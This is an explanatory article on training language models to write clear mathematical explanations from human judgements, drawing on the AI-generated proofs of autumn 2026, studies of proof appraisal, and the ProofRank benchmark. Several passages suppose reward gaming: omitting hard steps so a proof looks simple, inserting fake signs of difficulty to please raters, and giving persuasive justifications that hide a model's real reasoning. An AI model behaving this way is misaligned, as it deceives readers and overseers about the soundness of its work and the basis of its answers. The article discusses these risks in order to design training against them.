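# Training language models to explain clearly through reinforcement learning from human judgements

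## Why machine explanations are hard to read, and how feedback training works

A language model is a computer program that produces text, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can train a model to explain things more clearly by having people judge its explanations and then rewarding the kind they judged good. An explanation here is text written to help a person understand why a result holds or why a model gave an answer. Companies already use the same kind of training to make chatbots helpful and polite. Mathematics is a good subject for studying training for clarity because software can often check whether a mathematical argument is correct, so the judges can concentrate on whether it is clear.

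The need for clearer explanations became obvious in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced proofs of famous open problems faster than mathematicians could understand them.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to whoever settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can. OpenAI released the proof as a manuscript in English and as a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

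Few mathematicians doubted the result, but most learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting. He complained that it doesn't indicate which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another.

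Haste explains some of this. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its AI agents reached their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after launch, and that the Lean version took another 17 hours. OpenAI published three days later. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, called OpenAI's paper terribly written. But he told NPR that he had rushed out his own AI-heavy results too and was not happy with those either, though he said their introduction at least had the key ideas.

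Buckmaster and Alpöge followed up on 20 November with a 79-page paper on a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any external force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put this one in the middle. He could state its strategy in a sentence: numerically build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at successive scales, then use rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact solution. He thought the paper still needed work before it was a properly written proof. Hindustan Times (2026) also found a notice in the paper's repository that a numerical certificate on which the proof depends had not yet been released.

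OpenAI's October release was larger and more uneven. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described it in Information Age (2026) as 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI soon retracted three papers over an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes had invalidated their results. It claimed to have translated about 300 of the main results into Lean. One of Lee's senior colleagues read the paper solving one of his favourite problems and told her he would have thrown it in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor.

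One of the October results, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, fared much better. The hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It introduces no new concepts, and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. The experts' success is weak evidence that the manuscript was clear, though, because two of them, Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, had pioneered some of the techniques it uses. That earlier work may be why they understood it.

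Later on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no prose paper. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement that they had "full confidence" in it. But Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

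He had also written that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many outlets repeated the figure, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said it was a joke. The code really did run to 17 million lines, though the proof did not need that many. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, one of about 76,000 lines and one of about 300,000 lines meant for people to read. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese report on the rewriting, notes that only one of the original's 175,000 or so files contained any comments. Volunteers found that deleting the code that the final theorems never use would remove at most about 8% of it. Nearly all of the rest was in use because the argument itself was roundabout. Sernau cut more by expanding all the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplifying it across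 the old file boundaries, and then restructuring the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

Prose accounts have also begun to appear. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written one with the help of several AI models. Its second version, dated 22 November, ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by about 1 December he had also set out the core argument in 15 steps, and two other projects had published AI-assisted expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Nobody had independently reviewed either of those two expositions in full, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found in early December that no journal had yet published a complete human-readable account. Still, a central idea is starting to become clear.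 The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and these requirements conflict, much as a nonzero whole number cannot be both divisible by a million and smaller than a million.

### Correct, checked, legible, faithful

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof could convince only people who followed it, so they tended to learn that a result was true and why it was true at the same time. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann release that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". It helps to separate four properties. A result is correct if it is true. A proof is checked if a person or program has verified its steps. A text is legible to the extent that a reader can easily follow it and notice any errors. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what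 produced the model's answer.

A result can be correct long before anyone has a checked proof of it. If the Lean certification is right, the Riemann hypothesis was true for the 167 years in which nobody could prove it. A result can also be correct even if a particular proof of it fails. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

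A successful check has limits too. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in the file, and somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the famous problem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof eight days before the Riemann release:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
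- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the checking?

The Riemann proof did well on all four tests. Two independent tools matched its theorem to the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet run the same tests on many of the October results. A Lean check also verifies only the Lean text. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the manuscript published with it.

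A proof can be checked even if nobody can understand it. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Neal McBurnett, who followed the October release closely, writes that he downloaded all of its Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. Some of the difficulty comes from the format, since formal proofs tend to be longer than human ones. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Nobody can calculate it for the Riemann proof yet, because there is no finished human proof to compare it with.

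People also learn from proofs that no program has checked and that would fail if one did. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions, and fairly often contain small mistakes. Mathematicians share them and build on them anyway. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that being intelligible and giving insight is part of what makes something a proof, so the AI results do not qualify. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "proof", since either way the Lean files establish that the theorem is true without showing readers why.

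Faithfulness is the property that the autumn's arguments addressed least. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from Alpöge's note, and one line of the note shows what faithfulness involves. The proof studies a weighted count of the primes up to some number X, and it needs a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X long, a step that Alpöge expected to astonish fellow mathematicians. Someone may well write a lucid account of why √X is the right length, but even if that account were correct and checked, it would leave open what went on inside Claude when it made the suggestion.

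This hardly matters to someone who only wants to understand the theorem. Human mathematicians routinely leave out how they found a proof. But it matters when a model is explaining its own answer, for instance when a doctor wants to know why it recommended one treatment over another. A persuasive justification written afterwards could hide the real reason, and there is no Lean file to check the answer separately.

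### Why rewarding correct answers leaves clarity out

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is roughly a word or part of one). Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. A very large set of adjustable numbers inside the model determines those probabilities. Developers first set these numbers by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of existing writing. The model gains much of its knowledge this way, along with good and bad habits of explanation.

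Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes complete attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to write. In mathematics, the reward can come from a mechanical test, such as whether the final answer matches a known one or whether Lean accepts the proof. Such tests are inexpensive to run and don't become less reliable with repeated use, which makes them attractive when training needs many scores.

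Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem and five are correct. One of the five is clear and the other four are messy. Because the reward depends only on correctness, training reinforces all five equally, so messy writing is reinforced four times as often as clear writing.

The Riemann code is a real example of the same problem. Lean accepts both the 17-million-line version and the 76,000-line version, so a reward based only on whether Lean accepts the code would score them equally. Adding a bonus for brevity would not fix this, because the edition that Sernau's team meant people to read is about four times as long as their compact one.

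Training a model on correctness alone can indirectly encourage clear writing, because muddled steps may lead the model to a wrong answer. The model also keeps the habits it learned from human writing, at least for a while. Its text therefore need not become unreadable, but the training does not directly reward readability.

It is hard to say how much of the trouble in autumn 2026 came from training. Buckmaster blamed the rush for the state of his own papers, and Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage" and said that he should have cleaned it up before posting. Five days later, Claude itself wrote the code and documentation for the more readable edition, under human direction, which suggests that part of the problem was that nobody had asked for anything better. It is not known whether the new edition is clear, because according to its documentation no mathematician has read it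 through.

### The feedback loop

No program does for clarity what Lean does for correctness, so the reward has to start from people. The people who judge explanations for training are called raters, and they may be mathematicians or paid non-specialists. In outline the training goes like this:

1. The policy writes several explanations of the same thing, for example two accounts of why one step in a proof holds.
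2. Raters read the explanations and judge them, often just by picking the better of two.
3. Developers fit a reward model, which is a second model trained on those judgements to predict how raters would score a text they have not seen.
4. The policy writes a great many new explanations, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more probable.
5. Raters judge a sample of what the policy now writes, developers use the new judgements to correct the reward model, and the loop starts again.

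Reinforcement learning may need far more scores than any group of mathematicians could supply by hand, so the reward model uses a limited number of human judgements to score a much larger amount of text. Its predictions can become less accurate during training, because the policy's writing changes and no longer resembles the texts the reward model learned from. The fifth step is needed because only fresh human judgements can show whether the predictions are still accurate.

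This loop directly trains the model to write explanations that make a good impression on raters. Developers hope that impression reflects legibility. Correctness needs a separate check, since a reader can find a wrong argument clear, and in mathematics Lean or an expert can often provide one. Faithfulness is harder to check, because a rater comparing two accounts of the √X step sees only the text, not what happened inside Claude, and will presumably pick the one that reads better.

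## What makes an explanation good for a human reader

Raters can steer a model towards clear explanations only if they can recognise them. They often can, but they may disagree for good reasons, even about how to explain a simple theorem, such as the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 3².

### Two proofs about odd numbers

One way to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds for n = 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². So the claim holds for n + 1, and therefore for every n.

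Another way is to build a square out of L-shaped layers. Start with a single cell, wrap three cells around two of its sides to make a 2 × 2 square, then wrap five cells around that to make a 3 × 3 square, and so on. In this 4 × 4 square, each cell shows the number of its layer:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

Each layer has two more cells than the one before, because both arms of the L are one cell longer. The layers therefore contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 cells, and n layers make an n × n square.

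The inductive proof is easy to check and covers every n, but a reader has to know the formula n² before starting and may finish without any idea why squares are involved. Someone playing with the layers in the drawing could discover the formula unaided, and could also see what would change with different numbers, since layers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 cells build a triangle instead. But the drawing shows only one case, so a strict reader will want the remark about the arms of the L before accepting the claim for every n. Induction also works on theorems with no obvious picture, such as the fact that the first n odd cubes add up to n²(2n² − 1).

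A rater who wants to be certain may prefer the inductive proof, while one who wants to know why squares appear may prefer the proof that adds layers to a square. The raters agree about the mathematics, and both proofs rest on the fact that (n + 1)² is larger than n² by 2n + 1. An experienced reader may picture the extra layer while reading the algebra and find the inductive proof just as enlightening.

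Philosophers disagree about whether the explanatory value of a proof depends only on the proof or also on the reader. *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes both positions. In ontic accounts, only the proof matters. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof makes it evident how the theorem depends on a characteristic property of the objects in it, so that one can see how the theorem changes when the objects do. The layers seem to pass this test, because changing their sizes turns the square into a triangle. In epistemic accounts, a proof has explanatory value for a particular reader if it helps that reader understand, so the same proof can be a good explanation for a professor and useless to a student. The epistemic view suits training better, since the point of training a model to explain is to help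 its readers.

### Thurston's test and Tao's case against polish

The geometer William Thurston defended a similar view of mathematics as a whole. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians should judge their work by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly", not by how many theorems they prove. By that standard, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had achieved very little when it first came out.

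Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, quotes Thurston's test and says where AI writing fails it. The essay grew out of a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, so it predates the autumn's big proofs. Tao finds the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI proofs close to flawless, but says the text often dwells on trivialities and hurries past or even obscures the most interesting and novel parts. It also tends to leave out how the result relates to earlier work, and an overview to help readers decide whether the argument is worth their time. Gómez-Serrano later made much the same complaint about the Navier–Stokes manuscript.

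AI exposition is not always bad. Tao cites First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they have never posted online. Experts referee the AI answers for correctness and exposition. In the second batch, four AI systems attempted ten problems. For seven of the problems, the referees judged at least one system's solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

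Tao expects exposition to improve, but he worries that it could become too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they clearly rewrote several times. Tao calls this natural friction. Readers can see from it where to slow down, and they pick up some of the field's unwritten knowledge. A model that polishes a proof may remove this friction along with the typos and clumsy phrasing, making hard steps look as easy as routine ones, so that readers get through the text comfortably but learn little from it.

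As evidence, Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had covered in frustrated notes, and recalls that he came to understand how Bourgain thought by fighting through such papers. This is a weak argument for difficult writing, because many other readers presumably gave up on Bourgain and learned nothing. The argument about signals is stronger. A human author's struggles are evidence of where the difficulty lies because they are real. But if raters rewarded a model for friction, it could learn to scatter apologetic remarks through its proofs whether or not the steps beside them were hard. It would be better to ask the model which steps are hard and why, and have someone who knows the subject check the answer.

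Tao thinks that even when a proof is correct and readable, other mathematicians still have to digest it, accept it and eventually work it into the standard theory of the subject. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, which current AI tools mostly don't show. But he thinks acceptance depends on a community and that no author or tool can optimise it alone.

### How mathematicians appraise proofs

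Mathematicians praise proofs as deep, elegant, beautiful or insightful, and a developer could ask raters to look for any of these qualities. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) examined which of these words tend to describe the same proofs. The participants were 255 mathematicians, all volunteers recruited online, according to *The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs* (2015), a blog post about the study's method. Each participant thought of one proof they had recently read and rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The researchers ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. In measurements of many people, for example, it would group height, arm length and leg length, because all three reflect overall body size.

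The appraisals varied along four dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Aesthetics included words like "striking", "ingenious" and "profound". Beauty and simplicity were almost entirely unrelated in these ratings, although many mathematicians have equated them. Mathematicians tended to call a proof "explanatory" when they also found it useful, precise and not very intricate. Asking raters to judge elegance would therefore train a model towards something other than explanation.

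This study could not show whether mathematicians agree about a proof's qualities, because each rated a different proof. In a follow-up, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate the same proof using 20 adjectives. The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions.

The 2021 study by Mejía Ramos and colleagues came out almost the opposite way. It used comparative judgement, a method based on the finding that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one. Most people can tell which of two rooms is hotter more reliably than they can guess a temperature. The researchers showed 38 mathematicians pairs of proofs of the same proposition and asked which was the better explanation. To turn the choices into a scale they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proof i a number βᵢ and sets the probability that a judge prefers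 proof i to proof j at

P(i over j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

The researchers estimate these numbers from many comparisons and can then test whether different judges produce the same scale. The 38 mathematicians agreed extremely closely, and some of their preferences contradicted philosophers' claims about which types of proof explain.

The two results can be reconciled. "Explanatory" was not among the 20 adjectives in the earlier study, so mathematicians could disagree about a proof's beauty and still agree about how well it explains. The 2021 study also compared very different proofs, which probably made agreement easier. Mejía Ramos and colleagues list a one-line proof, a visual one, a proof by contradiction, one that uses Taylor series and one labelled "experimental". Two explanations written by the same model would usually be much more alike.

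The instructions matter most for training. The researchers told the mathematicians to judge how well each proof accounts for why the theorem holds, which is the ontic question, and to ignore whether any particular person would understand it. The mathematicians may have agreed so well partly because they didn't have to consider a reader. Raters who have to consider what a second-year student would understand might agree less. Still, the study gives a practical reason to define the quality precisely and ask for comparisons. Developers have to pay for more judgements where raters still disagree.

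Raters also influence one another. *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?* (Inglis and Aberdein) reports an experiment in which mathematicians' aesthetic judgements of proofs tended to move towards those of others. Raters who can see each other's scores may therefore appear to agree more than they would independently. Their opinions may also partly reflect how confident they feel. *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* (Kinnear and Inglis, 2025) reports a moderate association between how well undergraduates said they understood a proof and how highly they rated its aesthetics, but this doesn't establish which leads to the other.

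### ProofRank's five measures

People cannot read everything a model writes during training, so it would help if software could measure some of these qualities. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, built a benchmark called ProofRank to see how far this can go. It contains 382 hard competition problems at high-school level, each with a known final answer, and models have to write out a full solution. ProofRank measures five things:

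- conciseness, or how little of the text one could cut without changing the argument
- computational ease, or how well the proof avoids heavy calculation and long lists of cases
- cognitive simplicity, or how easy the ideas are to follow
- diversity, or how varied a model's techniques are over four attempts at the same problem
- adaptivity, or how often a model can prove something correctly by a technique the user asks for

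To measure conciseness, a language model called GPT-OSS-120B shortens each proof p as much as it can while keeping the logic intact. If p̃ is the shortened version and the bars count English words, the compressibility ratio is

C(p) = |p| / |p̃|.

Petrov and colleagues measure a proof's wordiness by dividing its original length by its length after shortening. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3.5, and one with nothing to remove scores 1. They use this ratio because a proof may be long simply because the problem is hard. The ratio matched human judgements of conciseness 59.9% of the time, compared with 42.3% for simply preferring the shorter proof. That is still poor, but the human annotators agreed with one another only 57.6% of the time, since different proofs were wordy in different ways.

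For computational ease and cognitive simplicity, GPT-OSS-120B compares two proofs and picks the better one. Its choices agreed with the annotators' 82.1% of the time on computational ease and 85.3% on cognitive simplicity. For diversity, it sorts a model's solutions by technique. The score is the entropy, −Σ P log P, where P is the share of solutions that use each technique. It is zero if all the solutions use the same technique and grows as they spread more evenly over several.

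ProofRank compares two proofs only if both have the right answer and a complete justification. When Petrov and colleagues dropped this rule, the ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 cases, and those of the other eight rose in 26 of 32. A wrong proof can look short and simple because it leaves out the hard part. In training, a model could be rewarded for the same kind of omission. A correctness gate is meant to prevent this by giving an explanation no reward for clarity unless its content passes a check for correctness.

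Of the 13 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, with the least calculation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the simplest proofs, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the most accurate and adaptive ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the wordiest, with an average ratio of 3.5. It often restated the goal, defined steps in great detail and repeated the result at the end.

The measures correlated only weakly with accuracy, at between 0.2 and 0.4, except for adaptivity, which requires correct proofs by definition. This supports the argument that rewarding correct answers does little to ensure clarity. The models differed much more in conciseness than in cognitive simplicity. The most concise model would beat the wordiest in about 99% of comparisons, but the model rated highest for cognitive simplicity would beat the lowest in only 65%. Either the models' ideas are about equally easy to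 follow, or the judge has trouble detecting the differences.

Users can change a model's style by asking, but the model usually loses some accuracy. Petrov and colleagues reran 11 models with prompts that pushed one measure in a chosen direction. In this table, all measures are rated on the same scale, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| What the prompt asked for | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy | Largest drop for any model |
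|---|---|---|---|
| Easier ideas | +66 | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Harder ideas | −262 | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Less calculation | +250 | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| More calculation | −181 | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Somewhat shorter | +634 | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Much shorter | +1,114 | −10.9 | −31.7 |

Asking for brevity reduced accuracy more than any other request. Models told to be brief skipped nontrivial steps or asserted them without proof. ProofRank counts an incomplete proof as a failure, so some of the lost accuracy comes from right answers with inadequate explanations. The milder prompt achieved more than half of the gain in conciseness with half the loss in accuracy. A training reward for brevity could cause the same trade-off unless the correctness gate also rejects proofs with gaps.

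It isn't clear that shorter explanations are better, because an expert may want a compressed argument while a beginner needs the steps it leaves out. For this reason, Petrov and colleagues don't say whether a higher or lower score is better on any measure except adaptivity. Their math problems come from school competitions, and they don't know whether the automatic judges would be as reliable on research mathematics.

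### How machine proofs differ from human ones

While ProofRank mostly compares models with one another, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models with Euclid in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to prove all 465 propositions of the *Elements*, giving them only each proposition's statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions they were allowed to cite. They then compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

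The models relied much more on the foundations than Heath did. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13% of Heath's. Opus also cited material from further back in the text. Li and colleagues number the propositions in order and measure the distance from each one to whatever it cites, so Proposition 4.4 is 25 places from Proposition 3.16. The mean distance was 111.2 for Opus and 86.3 for Heath. In Proposition 5.18, Heath's text combines three earlier theorems about proportion, while the AI proof starts from the definition of proportion.

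Some of this difference comes from how much each writer states explicitly. Roughly two thirds of Opus's proofs followed the same argument as Heath's but cited facts in finer or coarser detail, often naming basic ones that Heath leaves unstated. But the distances remained longer when Li and colleagues counted only citations from one theorem to another, so naming basic facts doesn't fully explain the difference. They expect such proofs to be harder to read, because a reader has to follow many small steps in place of one familiar theorem. They did not test this on readers, though, and a beginner who has forgotten the earlier theorems might find the small steps helpful. Their human baseline is also a single text, so they can't tell how much two human authors would differ.

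When the researchers explicitly told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, it still built proofs from the foundations almost as much as before. Wordiness in ProofRank was much easier to adjust. If building from the foundations does make proofs harder to follow, developers may have to train it away. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on human proofs or rewarding certain citations.

Citing established theorems also makes a proof shorter, and some people think brevity is a large part of comprehensibility. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, so that what the reader already knows from the library doesn't count toward the size. Letovsky adds that an AI can make a proof larger and harder to understand by failing to define something once and reuse it.

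Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured this kind of reuse in Lean proofs. If a proof needs the same ten-step argument in three places, proving it once as an intermediate claim and citing it three times removes 20 steps and adds about four for naming and citing it. Aryal calculated how much this kind of reuse could shorten each proof and what share of that reduction its author had achieved. The share was 31% in 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, compared with 73% in Mathlib.

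Part of that gap comes from automated tools, which write long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author would tidy by hand. On proofs that don't use these tools, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib. Mathlib is also unusually polished because contributors review and shorten its proofs before accepting them, but that doesn't explain the difference. Two human research projects that had not gone through Mathlib's review reached 82% on the same kind of proof. Only about 1% of the OpenAI proofs could have been cut to half their length, so the practical effect on length is small.

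The AI proofs also contained many intermediate claims that didn't make them shorter. Removing all such claims would have shortened 40% of the proofs, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Most of these claims were used exactly once, as are 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib. A claim used once can lengthen a proof but still help a reader by marking a stage in the argument, so although size is worth measuring, a smaller proof isn't always easier to understand. Similarly, the edition of the rewritten Riemann proof meant for people is the longer one.

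### What software can measure and what needs a reader

Software can check a Lean proof, count repeated arguments and unused claims, and measure how far back a proof's citations go. These measurements come directly from the proof and are easy to repeat. Conciseness, calculation, simplicity and choice of technique are harder to measure, and ProofRank relies on a language model to assess them. The model's judgements of calculation and simplicity are predictions of what a person would say, and Petrov and colleagues validated them against only 90 human judgements. Any of these measures could become less informative once developers train a model to score well on it.

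ProofRank has no automatic measure of insight, meaning whether a proof introduces ideas a reader could use elsewhere. Yet its human annotators agreed more about insight (85.1%) than about any other quality, and their agreement about elegance was 83.0%. These figures are rough, because they come from a few dozen pairs and most of the annotators were the benchmark's own authors. But they suggest that the qualities easiest to compute aren't the ones people recognise most easily. Simplicity is also a poor substitute for insight, since the correlation between the two was only 0.28 even in the annotators' own judgements.

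Judging whether a proof explains the right steps in detail also takes a reader, because how hard a step is depends on the reader's background. Software could verify both proofs about the odd numbers and report that the induction involves more algebra. But somebody has to ask a particular student to find out whether that student now sees why the total is a square.

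## Collecting judgements from mathematicians and other raters

A developer who wants to train a model on people's judgements has to decide who will judge, what they will read, how long they will have, and whether they will compare texts, score them or mark the places where they got lost. Each choice changes what the model learns. Take the main step of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which a model might explain in any of these ways:

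- Short: multiply all the primes on a finite list and add 1. The result has a prime factor that is missing from the list.
- Full: the same, followed by "because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1".
- Wrong: multiply all the primes on a finite list and add 1. The result is a new prime.

The wrong version is the easiest to remember, but it fails for the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, where the result is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509.

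### Who rates

A specialist will immediately reject the wrong version and may prefer the short one, because the reason it leaves out is obvious to them. A model trained only on specialists' choices could therefore become accurate but terse.

In research mathematics, though, specialists may be the only people who can spot a mistake. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts refereed AI answers to the project's ten problems. One answer, from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used a published result as though it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a negligible set of exceptions. The problem's central difficulty lay in that gap. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble locating the error.

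Mathematicians from another field need more definitions and motivation, so their choices would teach a model to write for a wider audience. But they also have to accept more of an argument without checking it. Another ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answer was clear except at its most crucial step, where it appealed to standard arguments and cited important works that were irrelevant to the claim. The specialists rejected it, but a mathematician from outside the field could easily have liked it.

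A student would probably choose the full version of Euclid's step. Students' choices would teach the model to give reasons, but students will miss many errors, and what they find clear depends on the courses they have taken. Paid non-specialists are easier to recruit, and they can notice undefined words or sentences that make no sense. But they might well choose the wrong version of the step, because it is short and ends neatly.

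Checking correctness first removes part of this danger. If specialists or Lean filter out the wrong version, the raters only have to choose between the short and the full one, and the best rater is then somebody like the intended reader. The model also needs information about who that reader is. Suppose six raters in ten are specialists who prefer the short version and four are students who prefer the full one. If the training data doesn't record which group made each choice, the model learns to give everybody the short version.

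### What raters see and how long they have

First Proof gave each solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, to hide its source from the referees. The referees could ask each other mathematical questions but had to make their own judgements. This was a sensible precaution because mathematicians' opinions of proofs tend to move towards those of others.

The order of reading is harder to control. Each problem had its own three referees, who read about three solutions each on average. By the last one they already knew the problem and the likely approaches, so a mediocre explanation could have seemed clearer to them than to a newcomer. Showing raters a reference solution has a similar effect. It helps them catch errors, but they can no longer tell whether the explanation alone would have taught them the argument. Developers can shuffle the order and record what each rater has already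 read, but raters will still know the earlier arguments when they judge later solutions.

Raters can also read a single passage instead of the whole proof. This takes less time and teaches the model to write clear steps, but it doesn't cover how the steps fit together. For example, the referees called one solution essentially flawless, but complained that it should have stated the role of its opening lemma before proving it. The lemma contained most of the argument, which a rater who read only the lemma could not have known.

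Raters also need time. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, a typical mathematical proof spends half a year or more in peer review, while First Proof's referees met for two days. They wrote two or three reports on each of 39 solutions, or 78 to 117 reports in total. If all 30 referees worked eight hours on both days, they had 480 hours, or roughly four to six hours per report.

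Raters with only ten minutes would have judged some of these texts differently. One solution about Möbius bands had no figures, which readers in that subject normally need, and the referees admired its notation only "once they disentangled it". Training on quick judgements would teach a model to make a good first impression, while training on slow ones would reward writing that holds up when checked carefully. A developer could ask raters for one judgement after ten minutes and another when they finish, since some future readers will also give up after ten minutes.

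### Comparisons, scores, rubrics and marked passages

Comparisons are the simplest judgements to collect, and mathematicians can agree closely on them. But a comparison doesn't record why raters preferred one text, or whether either text was good. If raters prefer the full version of Euclid's step to the short one, the model may learn to write longer texts rather than to give more reasons.

Scores can show that two answers are both bad. In October 2026, experts graded answers to First Proof's third batch of problems on a scale from −1 to 1. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the pass mark for correctness as 0.5. Because a wrong answer could score below zero, it was better for a system to submit nothing than to submit a wrong answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and received zero for each.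 In training, scores like these could encourage a model to admit that it cannot explain a step.

Developers should keep the individual scores, because averaging them loses information. An explanation that one referee scores 1 and another scores −1 has the same average as one that both score 0, but the first may suit one kind of reader very well and the second may suit nobody.

A rubric splits the judgement into separate questions, such as whether the text defines its terms and whether it justifies its hardest step. The resulting judgements depend heavily on how the rubric is worded. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two standards for grading proofs. Under the stricter one, written for olympiad solutions, a proof has a substantial fault if it lacks a necessary, nontrivial argument, even if the intended strategy is apparent. Under the other, which allows expert-level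 sketches, the same gap is minor if the proof states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it, even when a reader could not readily fill in the details.

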